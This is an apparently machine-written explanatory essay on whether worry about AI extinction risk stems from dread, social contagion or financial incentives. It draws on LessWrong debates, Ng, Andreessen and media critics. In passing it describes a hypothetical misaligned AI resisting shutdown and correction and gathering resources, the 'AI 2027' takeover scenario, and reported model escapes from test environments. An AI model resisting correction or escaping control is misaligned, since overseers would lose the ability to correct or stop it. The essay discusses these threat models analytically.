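# Is concern about AI extinction risk a product of psychology and social contagion?

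## What the claim says and what it could mean

Extinction-risk concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has a non-negligible chance of killing humanity or permanently disempowering it. Prominent AI scientists hold this belief, and so do the heads of several companies that build the most capable systems. Some critics doubt that the arguments for the risk explain why people believe in it. They attribute the concern to temperament, money and status, closed social circles, and the spread of frightening ideas from person to person.

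These critics do not all make the same claim. In 2011 Valentine joined the rationalists, a loose network of people who want to improve human reasoning. They meet mainly on the web forum LessWrong, and many of them have warned about AI for about two decades. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine told fellow members that "there's a real concern" behind the talk of doom, but suspected that dread with personal causes made the danger look worse than it probably is.

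Shyam Sankar was much harsher when he spoke to Fox News in September 2026. He is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to businesses and government agencies, including the US military. According to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), he said predictions that AI will destroy humanity have "no rooting in a technical reality". He blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. He called it a "doomsday cult" and an ideology that "has taken over the minds of our researchers".

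Valentine thinks a real danger frightens people more than it should, while Sankar thinks the danger has no basis. So a reader could accept everything Valentine wrote and still reject Sankar's conclusion.

### Three claims

The origin claim is that psychological and social causes explain why people hold the concern. Testing it requires evidence about when believers took up the concern, whom they knew at the time, what they had read, and whether equally well-informed people of a calmer temperament reach a different view. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) suggests that people have absorbed so much dystopian fiction that a robot uprising feels familiar and therefore likely. He says that worried people live in bubbles that make them more worried, and that those with an audience put out more warnings of doom because such warnings get attention. He adds that AI companies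 benefit when the public thinks their product is powerful enough to end the world. Researchers could test each of these mechanisms. If films create the fear, for instance, keen viewers of dystopian films should worry more than other people who know just as much about AI.

Sankar's evidence is weaker. In a CBS interview in October 2026, he spoke of a "mass psychosis" around AI and said that many researchers had started smoking to show colleagues how firmly they believe AI will cure cancer. He named no researchers and gave no evidence, according to International Business Times' *Palantir CTO Says AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking*. The anecdote is also about optimists, and if the diagnosis fits both people who expect a cure for cancer and people who expect extinction, it doesn't show which group is wrong.

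The inflation claim is that such causes push people's estimates of a real risk too high. Valentine's post fits both this claim and the origin claim. Judging whether an estimate is too high requires a benchmark, which is hard to find. Researchers could compare the worried community's estimates with those of outsiders who know the same facts. They could also check whether the community's shorter-range forecasts have erred on the side of alarm, or whether its estimates rise even when the technology isn't advancing. They would also have to look for pressures that can lower estimates, such as fear of ridicule.

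The falsity claim is that, because concern about the risk has psychological and social causes, the risk is not real. *'Attempted Coup': Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Slams Dangerous Ideology* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Donald Trump dismissed the fear of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", which is at least as strong a claim. A hoax requires someone who knows better, which fits poorly with the idea that sincere people caught the belief from one another. Evidence for the falsity claim has to be about machines, showing that nobody can build the systems in question, that engineers can keep them under control, or that even an uncontrolled system could not kill everyone.

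Hamiel does make arguments about the technology. He calls the prediction of imminent extinction "absolutely preposterous" because it relies on AI that rapidly improves itself, for which he sees no evidence, and on a superintelligence that does not exist. He also complains that people who predict extinction never explain how it would happen. The strength of these arguments does not depend on the psychology or social ties of the people who worry. He cites researchers at RAND, a US research institute, who could not show in any of their scenarios that AI could definitely create an extinction threat, but could not rule it out either. Hamiel takes this as the usual reluctance to rule out a minuscule probability, but the finding does not establish how large or small the probability is.

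The case of a hypochondriac shows how the claims differ. He has a headache, reads about brain tumours, compares symptoms with strangers on a forum and becomes convinced that he has cancer. The origin claim is true of him, because his anxiety and the forum explain his conviction. The inflation claim is probably true as well, if he puts his chances at 60% and his doctor would say well under 1%. But he may still have a tumour, and only a scan can show whether he does. His doctor can fairly ignore his conviction as evidence, since he would have felt it either way, and judge the probability from his symptoms, which make it low but above zero. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for concluding that a belief is false because of how it arose. No test like the scan exists for AI extinction risk, which may be one reason why the discussion turns so readily to the psychology of the people who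 worry about it.

### The argument that believers give

The argument for extinction risk is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work. Developers do not know how to specify everything humans care about in a way that a machine will reliably pursue, which *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes as the "alignment problem" or "control problem". A very capable system could therefore end up with a goal that differs from what its makers wanted. It would have reason to resist being switched off or corrected, because either would stop it from reaching the goal, and to gather resources, because they help with almost any goal. If it were also better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, people might be unable to stop it, and humanity could die out or lose control of its future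 even if the system had no wish to harm anyone. The standard example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and converts the whole world into them. Even a modest probability of extinction or loss of control is enough to worry people who accept this argument, because nobody could undo either.

Sceptics dispute different links in this chain. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped found modern AI, argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire for self-preservation. Hamiel thinks somebody would notice a runaway paperclip factory long before it threatened humanity. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the wider quarrel about AI to a single disagreement over whether continued progress will eventually produce autonomous agents beyond human control. One group of researchers expects that it will, while another considers this outcome of negligible probability, if not impossible,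 in the foreseeable future.

### Who counts as a doomer

The label "doomer" is older than the present argument about AI. By 2008 people on internet forums about peak oil, the moment when world oil production starts its final decline, were using it for those who expected society to collapse. Around 2018 an internet cartoon depicted the doomer as a despairing man in his twenties who has withdrawn from the world. Writers on AI then adopted the word. TechTarget reported that "AI doomerism" emerged as a name for a particularly extreme subset of the people who worry about existential risk, and speakers use it more often to insult others than to describe themselves. The post *some reasons to not say doomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that "doomer" sounds like "boomer", already a term of mockery, and that it turns an opinion about evidence into an identity. Some people in AI safety do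 use the word among themselves as shorthand, without malice.

The word "doomer" has no agreed definition. That post describes a party where people understood the word differently from its author, who had assumed that a doomer puts the chance of catastrophe above roughly 80%. An online explainer, *What is an "AI doomer"?*, distinguishes people who find extinction plausible enough to justify costly precautions, people who think it highly probable, and people who think it inevitable and not worth resisting. Many AI researchers and heads of laboratories hold the first view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, holds the second. The third is rare, although it is the one the cartoon depicts.

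People in these debates usually express their view as a p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The shorthand goes back at least to a 2009 comment on LessWrong and became widely known in 2023. The technology journalist Casey Newton has given 5%, and Yudkowsky gives more than 95%. Critics may call both of them doomers, yet Newton's figure means he thinks there is a 95% chance that AI won't cause such a catastrophe. An explanation for near-certainty, such as despair or trauma, may not explain why someone considers catastrophe unlikely but possible. Temperament and social circle could also help explain confidence on the other side, such as that of the investor Marc Andreessen, who has put his p(doom) at zero.

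A p(doom) is a degree of belief; nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. The figures are also hard to compare, because people attach them to different events:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gives more than 10% for human extinction within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK government's AI institute, gives 50%, on the condition that somebody builds superintelligence.
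- Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, said in 2023 that he saw about a 20% chance of an AI takeover, but about a 50% chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

A single question in a 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely extinction "or similarly severe" disempowerment was, and the median answer was 5%. Hamiel objects that being disempowered is quite different from being dead. He adds that if disempowerment counts, his own p(doom) "is certainly higher than 0".

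Some writers suggest that a p(doom) works mainly as a social signal that a person belongs to the group that takes the subject seriously. Geoffrey Hinton's answers complicate this view. Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered his estimate to 10% to 20% to account for what other people thought.

### How the concern became public

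In the 2000s, people discussed AI extinction risk mostly on web forums and around the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a larger readership in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the discussion had spread beyond specialists. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who study the harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, objected that the letter gave speculative dangers too much attention. Bristow and colleagues record that these critics used words such as "fearmongering", "fetish" and "pseudo-religious". Academic critics of the AI industry were therefore calling the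 concern a kind of religion some years before Sankar did, though they share little of his politics.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement gave no probability or date, so people with very different p(doom)s could sign it.

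The statement's organisers wrote in a preamble that it can be hard to voice concern about the gravest risks and that they wanted to open up discussion, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). If they were right, some signatories had held the view earlier but kept quiet, and part of the apparent surge in 2023 was people disclosing a concern they already had. A critic can answer that a list of famous names is also well suited to getting undecided people to adopt the signatories' view.

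Two publications in 2025 made the danger more concrete. In April the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released "AI 2027", a scenario that went viral, in which AI systems take over AI research and slip out of human control within a few years. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title fairly summarizes their thesis. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* calls the book's view of superintelligence "terrified (and some say terrifying)".

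In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed an open letter to the US government. They asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Two OpenAI models had reportedly just escaped from a closed test environment. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that reached a far larger audience. Hamiel, Sankar and Trump made their attacks in the following weeks.

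### Contagion and homophily

Concern about AI extinction risk has spread in twenty years from a few forums to the staff of the largest AI companies, but ideas can spread in several ways. In social contagion, a person adopts a belief or feeling because their contacts have it, and would not have adopted it otherwise. Homophily is the tendency of people who are already alike to associate. Suppose six flatmates are all vegetarians. One of them may have persuaded the other five, vegetarians may have looked for a flat together, or all six may have watched the same documentary about slaughterhouses. A visitor who came to dinner once could not tell which had happened without knowing when each flatmate stopped eating meat and who had moved in by then.

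*Some reasons to not say doomer* observes that people's beliefs about AI resemble those of the people around them, so the more and the less pessimistic form clusters. Any of the three histories of the flat would produce such clusters. Even proof that the concern spread by contagion would not show that it is false. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein coined the term "availability cascade" for a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one.

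The letter of July 2026 has the same ambiguity. Worried people may seek jobs at companies that talk about safety, and once there, they may take on their colleagues' mood. The signatories may also have read the same internal reports about what the models did in testing. A colleague who passes on such a report gives them a reason to worry that does not depend on how the colleague feels. Nobody can tell from a list of 1,100 names how many signatories each explanation applies to.

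## The view that shared dread drives the concern

Michael "Valentine" Smith has tried to explain how intelligent people could talk one another into dread of AI. He knew the people he was writing about because he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clearer thinking, and was a senior instructor there. He mostly left the rationalist scene in late 2018. CFAR began by taking over training programmes from what is now MIRI, whose staff were spending so much time on them that their AI research suffered. Valentine recalls that people came to CFAR's first workshops partly out of fear of AI and partly out of excitement.

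Few critics have watched worried people so closely for so long. But he did so mostly in the 2010s, and had less chance to observe the many people who became concerned after ChatGPT's release.

### Fear as an addiction

In late 2022 Valentine posted *Here's the exit* on LessWrong for readers whose fear of AI was damaging their lives. His own fear had been worst in 2015 and 2016, and he wrote that he more or less had to break down before he could stop.

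Valentine starts from the body's alarm system. When somebody meets a bear, their heart races and their muscles get ready to fight or run, which helps because the next minute decides whether they live. Nobody's survival depends on what they do about AI in the next minute. He concludes that a person whose heart pounds at the thought of AI is misperceiving the situation, and that the alarm comes from an older distress they cannot bear to feel. In his account, thinking about AI distracts them from that distress but doesn't remove it, so they soon feel it again and go back to thinking about AI.

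Valentine understands all addiction this way. A man who drinks because he feels inadequate gets a few hours of relief, then wakes up feeling as inadequate as before, with another reason to drink. He believes rationalists use intense abstract thought in place of alcohol, and they never run out of it. Anyone who tries to stop feels the original distress more sharply, as a drinker does in withdrawal. He therefore advises them to go slowly. When they start thinking about AI, he suggests they pause for a few seconds, notice their breathing and their feet, and carry on with the day.

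Valentine wrote that the arguments about the danger of AI might be perfectly correct and a frightened person could still be using them as a drug. He complained that people in this state cannot see the problem clearly, so their work on it tends to make things worse. Some readers thought this too strict. One answered that people still struggling with their fears have probably done almost all the important work in history. Another warned that the search for old wounds can take over a person's life just as AI can.

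Another reader tested the inference about the body with a puzzle. Somebody is locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door opens with a five-digit code, and trying every code at one per second takes almost 28 hours. The danger is real but not immediate. A defender of Valentine replied that patience helps someone work through 100,000 codes and a pounding heart doesn't. That is a good defence of Valentine's advice, but it doesn't support his diagnosis that the panic has another source. People's hearts also pound while they wait for a biopsy result or a verdict, and nobody infers that they are really upset about something else. Panic about AI may likewise be a response to AI itself, even if it is useless.

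Valentine also answered doubters in advance, telling readers that any need they felt to ask about the real AI problem came from the addiction. Critics objected that he could say the same to anyone about anything they cared about, including a baseball team, and that he had assumed everyone shared his experience.

### A cry that others echo

Two and a half years later, he wrote more cautiously in *Consider chilling out in 2028* and turned to what happens when frightened people meet.

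In this account, an infant is in pain and nobody picks him up. He has no words yet, and no idea of a mother or of time, so he doesn't remember the pain as a particular event. It becomes part of what the world feels like to him. As an adult, he still wants somebody to hold him, but the only way he can ask is by describing a horrifying world, which he does very well if he is clever.

Then he finds others with the same background. He tells them how bad things are with AI, and they agree. This soothes him a little, because somebody has finally responded, but it doesn't comfort him, because they have responded to what he said about AI and not to the pain. So he says it again, more strongly and with worse details, and so do they. Eventually the group agrees that humanity is almost certainly finished, and every member has heard the others confirm it. A friend of Valentine's compared the pattern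 to a Shepard tone, an acoustic illusion in which a looping sound seems to rise for ever.

He thinks members would find this hard to notice because the pain affects the judgement they would use to look for it. The real danger also makes it harder to notice, because a frightened person who is told they seem frightened can truthfully reply that AI is dangerous, and the conversation goes back to AI.

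Valentine supports this view with two memories. At rationalist parties in the 2010s, he writes, people often ended up talking about infinite torture or Boltzmann brains, hypothetical minds that form by chance out of stray particles. Nobody can do anything about a Boltzmann brain, so he suspects people enjoyed the horror. He also remembers a retreat, probably in 2015, where he was explaining to a facilitator how humanity ignored its real problems. The man said he didn't understand everything but that Valentine seemed upset, and offered him a hug. Valentine started crying. Looking back, he thought his ideas had been sensible and that underneath them he was just upset.

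The hug is good evidence about Valentine, but the party talk is weaker evidence about the others, because clever people also enjoy Boltzmann brains as a puzzle.

Valentine's account involves homophily as well as contagion. He suspects that LessWrong has long attracted people with a particular kind of early pain, who would have arrived distressed whatever the other members said. In his account, they then raise one another's alarm. If attraction explains most of the distress, newcomers should already be unusually distressed when they join. If members frighten one another, their distress should grow with time spent together and shrink when they leave. He reports no measurements of newcomers' distress or of how members' distress changes over time.

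### How much of it he believes

Valentine himself writes in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that he isn't sure anything like this is happening. He offers childhood pain as one example of a mechanism that could make people fixate on doom whether or not it is coming. His father preferred another explanation, that people know they will die, cannot face it, and see the end of the world instead.

When a reader took Valentine to be questioning whether the risk was real at all, he answered that the chance it is all projection is above zero, but close to it. So he is claiming that people exaggerate the risk, and proposing a mechanism to explain why. But he never says how large the exaggeration is, so a reader with a p(doom) of 20% can't tell how far to lower it. Halving the figure would still leave a 10% chance of catastrophe.

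He also believes that the fear affects the danger. People who think only about not hitting a tree tend to steer into it, and Valentine suspects the AI-risk community of doing something similar. He thinks CFAR's main contribution was arguably its part in inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI. If he is right, dread has made AI more dangerous, which is another reason to worry about it.

### Why frightening predictions travel

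Another of Valentine's claims does not depend on childhood pain. In the comments under *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he argued that a prediction spreads better when it frightens people, whether or not it is true. Readers pass on what alarms them, and the next readers pass on the most alarming parts. Because rationalists care about truth, the prediction also has to sound plausible. Over time, he thinks, the surviving predictions are plausible and terrifying, and accuracy matters less than it should.

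Valentine pointed to a possible example in the same discussion. A commenter had written that a single clever insight would close at least half the remaining distance to human-level AI, that serious people were working on it, and that describing it would be dangerous. Valentine replied that he couldn't tell whether this was an honest report of a complicated argument or an idea that spreads because people are already fixated on doom. He treated it as a "maybe" and mostly ignored it. Another reader complained that others could refute the idea if the commenter would only explain it. Keeping the idea secret makes sense if it is dangerous, but it also prevents others from correcting it if it is mistaken.

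The reception of "AI 2027" is better evidence. "AI 2027" has a footnote on its front page saying that its authors' median estimates were somewhat later than 2027. One commenter guessed that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. Yet the scenario set in 2027 went viral, and an outsider who saw it could easily conclude that the whole community expected disaster by then. Even Valentine hadn't known about the later dates until the commenter told him.

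Strategy, as well as fear, could explain this pattern. If superhuman AI is two years away, governments have to act now, but if it is fifteen years away, they have time. People who want to influence governments therefore have good reason to discuss the early case first, and the same commenter partly defended the emphasis on these grounds. Another replied that the attention people give to short forecasts has a different source, and is unlikely to match the amount that good strategy would call for.

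Even if Valentine is right about how predictions spread, he has not explained why people make them. One commenter imagined someone called Jane McKindaNormal, who has never heard of LessWrong and writes "AI 2027" by herself. Rationalists might still circulate her scenario because it frightened them, but their fears couldn't be the reason she believed it. Selecting frightening predictions can distort what the public hears and what rationalists take to be the common view, but it need not affect someone who has worked through the question alone.

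### Doom as an excuse

Nate Showell, a commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed a more ordinary motive than infant trauma, which is the wish to avoid small, unpleasant tasks. Someone with overdue bills and a sink full of dishes is entirely able to deal with them, but they hardly matter if the world is about to end. In Showell's account, believing that it is lets the person put the tasks off and even feel brave for confronting the worst possibility. Showell sees the same habit in people who spend their free time on podcasts that blame everything on capitalism or the decline of civilisation.

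The hypothesis fits some remarks that Valentine hears in the community, such as that there is no point in saving for retirement, but it would also be sensible for people who sincerely expected to be dead by 2040 to stop saving. Whether they still wash the dishes is a better test, because a dirty kitchen is just as unpleasant next week whether or not the world ends in 2035. A believer who saves nothing but keeps a clean kitchen is probably acting on the forecast, while one who neglects both may be using it as an excuse, or may be unwell or busy.

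Another commenter accepted that this motive could draw some individuals into AI safety, but strongly doubted that it explained why the field exists or why its members predict what they do. Some members don't use the apocalypse as an excuse to avoid work. One reader reported working 50 to 70 hours a week on projects for the community, and expected to work about as hard if advanced AI were 15 years further off. A commenter sympathetic to Showell recommended a social life outside the field and empirical research, which involves plenty of mundane tasks. If the concern is mainly an excuse, it should fade in people who follow that advice.

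### Readers who fit the description and readers who do not

Several readers recognised themselves in Valentine's posts. One wrote that the 2022 post described how they used to operate and would have been tremendously good advice at the time. This reader still thought AI might kill everyone. Another said that much of their thinking about AI strategy had been escapism, and that learning to stop had been a key step towards making progress on the problem.

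If dread had sustained these two people's belief in the danger, the belief should have weakened once they had the dread under control, and apparently it did not. A critic could answer that a belief can persist after the dread that caused it has eased, because by then the person may have a career and friends that depend on the belief.

Others hold the belief and say they have never felt the dread. Two readers of the 2022 post said their inner experience was nothing like the one it described, yet one of them still expected AI to wipe out humanity. A reader of *Consider chilling out in 2028* found it quite plausible that AI would bring doom before 2030. This reader drifts towards optimism by default, but has to check whether that is a mistake when OpenAI does something striking.

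Some people also have the distress without the belief. One commenter has a lifelong anxiety disorder but isn't very worried about AI. Another claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most of the community, but expected advanced AI to take much longer than most of them did.

Valentine answered that trauma takes many forms, and that most of them don't lead to fear of AI, just as most don't lead to alcoholism. That is reasonable, but it makes his account harder to refute. Unless he can specify in advance which kind of pain leads to fear of AI, a traumatised sceptic will never count as evidence against it. We also can't tell from the comments how common each sort of reader is, because the commenters chose to reply. But if they are right about themselves, some people believe in the danger without feeling the dread, and others live with distress but don't believe in the danger.

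### Whether anyone could test it

One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* found the trauma story too much like Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be wrong. Valentine replied that he wasn't assuming his opponents were wrong. He wanted both sides to agree in advance on signs that would show whether he was right, and to look for them in January 2028.

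Valentine's answer to the charge is fair, but he also told believers that their arguments for the danger, however compelling, could not show whether subconscious terror was affecting them. He compared them to people having a panic attack in a burning building, who will cope badly however good the evidence of fire is. The comparison is sound as far as it goes, but a believer who is asked why he is worried will naturally give his reasons, and Valentine has already set those aside.

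A commenter replied that terror and danger are separate questions, since either can be present without the other. If terror does make a person's arguments untrustworthy, he should rely less on them and more on what he would have believed without them, which may still be that the risk is substantial. The commenter described a 5% to 20% chance of doom within ten years as a relatively popular position, and thought that allowing for terror would change little about what people ought to do.

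Another commenter argued that strong evidence should still persuade people unless the distortion is overwhelming. The May 2023 statement had eminent signatories, which made it unlikely that amateurs had simply fallen for a theory that experts could recognise as wrong. Researchers have also recorded AI systems misbehaving in ways predicted in earlier arguments. One reader found it implausible that childhood trauma had impaired the judgement of so many accomplished scientists on this question but not on questions where others could check their answers.

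One commenter proposed a test that could be run now, by comparing the subjects that occupy the community with the subjects that ought to. The commenter thought the question of when advanced AI will arrive grips people more than its strategic importance justifies. Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside an AI system, has much less emotional pull but, in the commenter's view, matters more to strategy. If dread drives the community, its members would be expected to spend too much time on arrival dates. The commenter guessed that most people in AI safety do this, while a separate group does not, and Valentine had the same impression. Neither had collected data, and people would disagree about how much attention arrival dates deserve, but outsiders can at least observe how a community spends its time.

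One reader suggested that researchers also measure mood, with a standard questionnaire or the heart-rate sensor in a smartwatch. They could see whether people feel worse once the arguments convince them, and whether those who take up exercise or meditation become less likely to believe in the risk. Valentine loved the idea. He distrusts people's reports about their own minds, and recalled a published claim that ice-cold water in one ear had led patients to give up absurd beliefs for a few minutes and later deny having done so. Yudkowsky tried the cold water and reported no notable change of mind, but he would have reported the same if it had worked and he had then denied it, as the patients did. A heart-rate sensor wouldn't rely on self-reports, although it couldn't show why a person's heart was racing.

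### Breakdown and violence

Some people in or near the community have suffered far worse than symptoms of anxiety such as a racing heart. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, discusses reported breakdowns and violence in *The Rationality Trap*. In 2026 there was also an attack at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Readers of *Here's the exit* added their own accounts. One had spiralled badly in 2018 and felt that only luck had got them out. Another mentioned a large number of psychotic breakdowns around the field but gave no figure. A third, who came to the community at a vulnerable time, said that its ideas could catalyse a breakdown, but that they did not blame it for the original distress. Someone with no first-hand experience of the field asked whether things were really that bad, which is hard to tell from stories like these.

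The widest set of observations came from a rationalist who had talked to a few hundred people over twelve years as they began to take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously. The rationalist thought this change was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some people could no longer buy a hot chocolate without agonising over better uses for the money, and others could not simply enjoy an afternoon at the beach.

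In these cases the belief seems to have come before the distress, the reverse of Valentine's order. Parents who think their children will not live to grow up have good reason to feel dreadful, and their distress doesn't show that some older pain produced the belief. The reader who was already vulnerable fits Valentine's order better. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need to find out whether the belief or the distress came first in a representative sample of people, including those who never broke down.

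They would also need to know the size of the group the cases came from and how many breakdowns to expect in it anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in 200 has a serious breakdown in any given year for ordinary reasons. Among the 30,000 people who signed the open letter of March 2023, that would come to 150 breakdowns a year even if AI had nothing to do with any of them, so a list of 20 cases would not show an unusually high rate. But if all 20 came from a circle of 1,000 people who lived and worked together, the ordinary rate would predict only five, and the circle would have a serious problem.

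Even a high rate would not show what caused it. Many rationalists are young, work long hours and have moved across the world to live among strangers, any of which could harm their health. A fair comparison would be with people who lead similar lives but don't fear AI, such as doctoral students or start-up employees. It would also have to allow for Valentine's suspicion that LessWrong attracts people who are already in pain.

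Violence is rarer still, and a handful of attacks is too few to show whether people who fear AI commit more of it than others of the same age and background. Reports of an attack are a poor basis for judging the attacker's state of mind, let alone that of thousands of people who have attacked nobody. A belief that everyone is about to die could contribute to violence, so anyone who spreads that belief has reason to look out for listeners who are in trouble, whether or not it is true.

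## The view that incentives and a closed community sustain the concern

Other critics look for the source of the concern in what worried people gain from it, rather than in what they feel, as Valentine did. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found the Google Brain research team, made this case in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch. He asked why people who understand AI would warn of human extinction, which he considers closer to science fiction than to science, and answered that such warnings bring rewards.

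### What a warning can earn

A company that trains large models can use alarm about AI to press governments to burden its competitors, including those that give their models away. An entrepreneur can use it to impress investors, who may infer that a technology able to destroy the world is worth a great deal. Alarm is also an easy way to get attention. It lets people present themselves as saviours, as when a company promises that its product, unlike its rivals', will be safe, or a legislator promises to protect voters from a danger that colleagues ignore. Somebody who persuades lawmakers to regulate AI can then sell companies help with the new rules. Ng saw this last conflict of interest in a prominent backer of SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California.

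These rewards explain why someone might sound worried but not why anyone is worried, because a person can exaggerate for investors without believing it. To explain the worry itself, Ng describes a process he says he has watched, in which people make a mild remark about the dangers of AI, receive praise or attention for it, and become more alarmist over time. Commitment and consistency bias, the wish to stay in line with one's earlier statements, then keeps them going. Someone who has warned at several conferences that AI may kill everyone will find it hard to say at the next one that he has changed his mind.

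Ng doesn't name anyone this happened to, but researchers could test for it by collecting ten years of public statements from prominent people who worry about AI and checking whether their estimates of the risk rise after applause and never fall. They would have to allow for AI's progress over the same period, which could raise estimates on its own. The pressure to stay consistent also affects people who have publicly dismissed the risk. Ng had written against exaggerated fears of AI the Halloween before, and he too would have found it awkward to recant.

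Ng writes that the motives behind any particular person's actions are hard to guess, so when he argues about a policy he sticks to its likely effects, such as whether it would stifle open-source software. By that standard, his list of incentives is not an argument against any particular safety law. He also discloses that he strongly favours open source and the AI community.

### Baptists and bootleggers

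In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen sorted people who warn about AI by motive, using an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle about laws against selling alcohol. Baptists supported such laws because they believed that drink ruined lives, while bootleggers supported them because they could charge more for illegal liquor. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source rivals. He warned that the bootleggers tend to get what they want. He also suspected that many apparent Baptists were really bootleggers, since universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to raise the alarm.

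The analogy explains well how a bad law can pass with good people behind it. It doesn't explain the Baptists' belief, since they preached against drink before anyone made money from a ban. Drink also did ruin lives, regardless of who profited from Prohibition. And if being paid to warn about a danger makes someone a bootlegger, a doctor whose hospital pays her to warn patients about smoking is one too.

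Andreessen also has a stake, since his venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, the companies he expects regulation to hurt. Researchers inside AI companies can face consequences for publishing bad news. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher at the company said that claims about AI's downsides had to meet a much higher bar than claims about how good it will be. People can therefore have financial reasons to dismiss the risk as well as to proclaim it, in addition to any psychological reasons for staying calm.

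### Fear as a sales pitch

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna are critics of the AI industry, but they share Ng's suspicion about investors. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they note that nearly all "AI Doomers" think AI development is good on balance, and that many have built careers on it. According to Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, they accept that some signatories of public statements about AI risk are genuinely concerned. They sum up their view of the others as "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", arguing that these signatories use the supposed danger to advertise the power of the systems and so attract money, either for companies, as with Elon Musk and Sam Altman, or for research centres, as with Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

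The writer Adam Becker extends the argument to sincere people. He wrote in The Atlantic that those who predict superintelligence will destroy humanity serve the same interests as those who expect it to solve every problem, because both make the technology seem immensely powerful. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares's book promotes the technology they ask companies not to build. The book could have that effect on readers, but this wouldn't explain why they believe what they wrote.

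Newer versions of the argument concern particular products. In April 2026 The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic called it too dangerous for general release while preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had said much the same of its model GPT-2 in 2019, but later released it, with little effect beyond making people more curious about OpenAI. The article also suggests why such warnings persuade. Studies going back to the 1940s show that an argument can gain force when the speaker admits its weaknesses, especially with a sceptical audience.

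Critics repeated the argument after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interpreted the insiders' warnings as a claim that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that tales of escaping AI agents win press coverage and impress investors, and that the environmental damage the companies do is the greater threat. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made the milder claim that a warning can also serve as an advertisement.

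In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) accused Coxon and Hubinger of "criti-hype", hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. The term fits Coxon badly, because he had just left the company whose product he was supposedly promoting. Jones is more convincing in criticizing journalists, who repeated round numbers such as 10% and seldom asked for evidence. They should have asked for it regardless of Coxon's motives.

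If AI companies are using fear to sell their products, it doesn't seem to be working on the public. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Opinion has worsened even as more people use AI. The article compares the CEOs' warnings to a hypothetical iPhone launch at which Steve Jobs said the phone might destroy attention spans. A defender of the sales theory could reply that the warnings are aimed at investors and large customers, who may pay more for a product that frightens everyone else. Altman seems to take the theory seriously, at least about his competitors. He called the restrictions on Mythos "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon released its own security tool with restricted access.

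Those two decisions fit the marketing theory, but they would also make sense if both tools were dangerous. Even The Straits Times considered Anthropic's evidence that Mythos could find serious flaws unsettling. The same article said that talk of existential risk had gone out of fashion among executives, who had moved on to job losses and cyberattacks. If executives had once used extinction to sell AI, they had apparently switched to other warnings by the spring of 2026. The extinction warnings that drew attention that September came from employees.

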